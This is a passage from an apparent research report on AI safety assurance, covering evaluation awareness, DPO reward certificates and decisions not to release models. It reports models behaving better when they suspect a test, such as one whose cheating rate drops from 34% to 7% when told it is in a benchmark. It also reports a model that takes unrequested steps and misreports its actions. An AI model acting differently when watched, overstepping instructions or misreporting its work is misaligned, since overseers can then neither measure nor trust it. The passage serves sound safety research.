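The policy must also behave the same way in both settings, and that is hard to assume with current models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

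A model can consider that it might be in an evaluation without acting on that possibility. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behavior in OpenAI's safety evaluations with their behavior in similar real situations. All six did worse in the evaluations. Stating that the situation was an evaluation made no significant difference. Stating what the evaluation was meant to measure changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted them in opposite directions.

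The effect can also make a model look better behaved than it is. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate dropped from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment in one environment, and peralice calls it tentative. But if a test contained such a cue and real use did not, the test would measure 7% for a behaviour that occurs 34% of the time. Running it on ten times as many prompts would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 34%.

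Nobody seems to know how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour across a whole safety assessment. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where this awareness shaped a concrete choice, and found them in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, no one can adjust a bound like 3/n to account for the effect.

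The differential privacy proofs don't have this weakness because they concern how the developer trained the model. They hold even if the policy behaves differently on inputs that look like tests.

### Pipelines with no reward model

With DPO, a developer has no separate reward model to certify before the policy exists. The only learned reward is the policy's implicit one, β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

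Some of the earlier proofs become simpler as a result. Putting the implicit reward into the formula for the ideal optimized policy gives

π_ref(y|x)·exp(log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))) = π(y|x),

with Z(x) = 1. A DPO policy is therefore exactly the ideal optimized policy for its own implicit reward, however early training stopped. The gap β·KL(π‖π*), which complicates every statement about PPO, is zero. If the implicit reward were within ε of the true reward on every response, the shortfall would be at most 2ε with nothing to add.

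That doesn't make the error bound easier to get. It also means a certificate can't be reused, because each new policy has a new implicit reward. For privacy, unlearning and poisoning, the developer has to certify policy training itself.

DPO can't easily use the corrections made during optimization either. Weighted preference optimization (WPO) weights each comparison by how likely the current policy is to write the two responses. Ackermann and colleagues show that this corrects for changes in the policy only if the original responses came from a uniform distribution, because WPO doesn't divide by the responses' probability under the policy that wrote them. In their experiments, WPO and DPO finished within about three points of each other, and both got worse with longer training on the summarization task.

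So for DPO, most of the assurance about behaviour has to come from checking the finished policy. HC-RLHF's safety test would work on that policy almost unchanged, since it needs only responses to held-out prompts and a human or automated scorer.

### Deciding not to release a trained model

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Safety researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that testers found the model could take steps the user hadn't asked for and then misreport its actions. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

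This is the "No Solution Found" outcome on a large scale, and it shows the drawback of testing late, since OpenAI had already trained the model. But it's hard to see which certificate on a reward model would have caught the problem. Overstepping instructions and misreporting work happen over the course of a task, and a bound on the reward model's error for typical responses provides little information about such behavior.

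Evidence against release is also easier to get than evidence for it. A few serious failures can justify holding a model back, and that decision doesn't require 3,000 clean prompts. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the failures testers still find are even stronger evidence against release. Hsu and Arnesen's results complicate this a little, because a model that misreads a test's purpose may fail the test but behave well in real use.

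To justify a release, developers can write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A formal guarantee can support one step of that argument and has the advantage of explicit assumptions, but the step may be small. The HC-RLHF theorem, for example, deals with sampling error, which is probably a smaller problem than those it leaves open. Developers would still have to show that the learned cost matches real harm on the policy's own responses, that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, and that the policy doesn't behave differently when tested.

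The Institute for Security and Technology argues in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that testing before deployment remains necessary but can't be the main basis for assurance. It wants more weight on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorization, and sees AISI's work on safety cases moving in the same direction. In *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI described a similar mixture of fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits designed to provoke bad behaviour, and acknowledged that each has limits.

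Monitoring real use avoids the problem of unrepresentative prompts, but it finds failures only after they have happened. AISI's warning was about this kind of oversight. A staged release at least limits the number of people affected. If a developer first gives a policy to users who send 3,000 prompts, a failure rate of 0.1% means about three failures, and the developer can still withdraw the policy before a million prompts produce a thousand failures.
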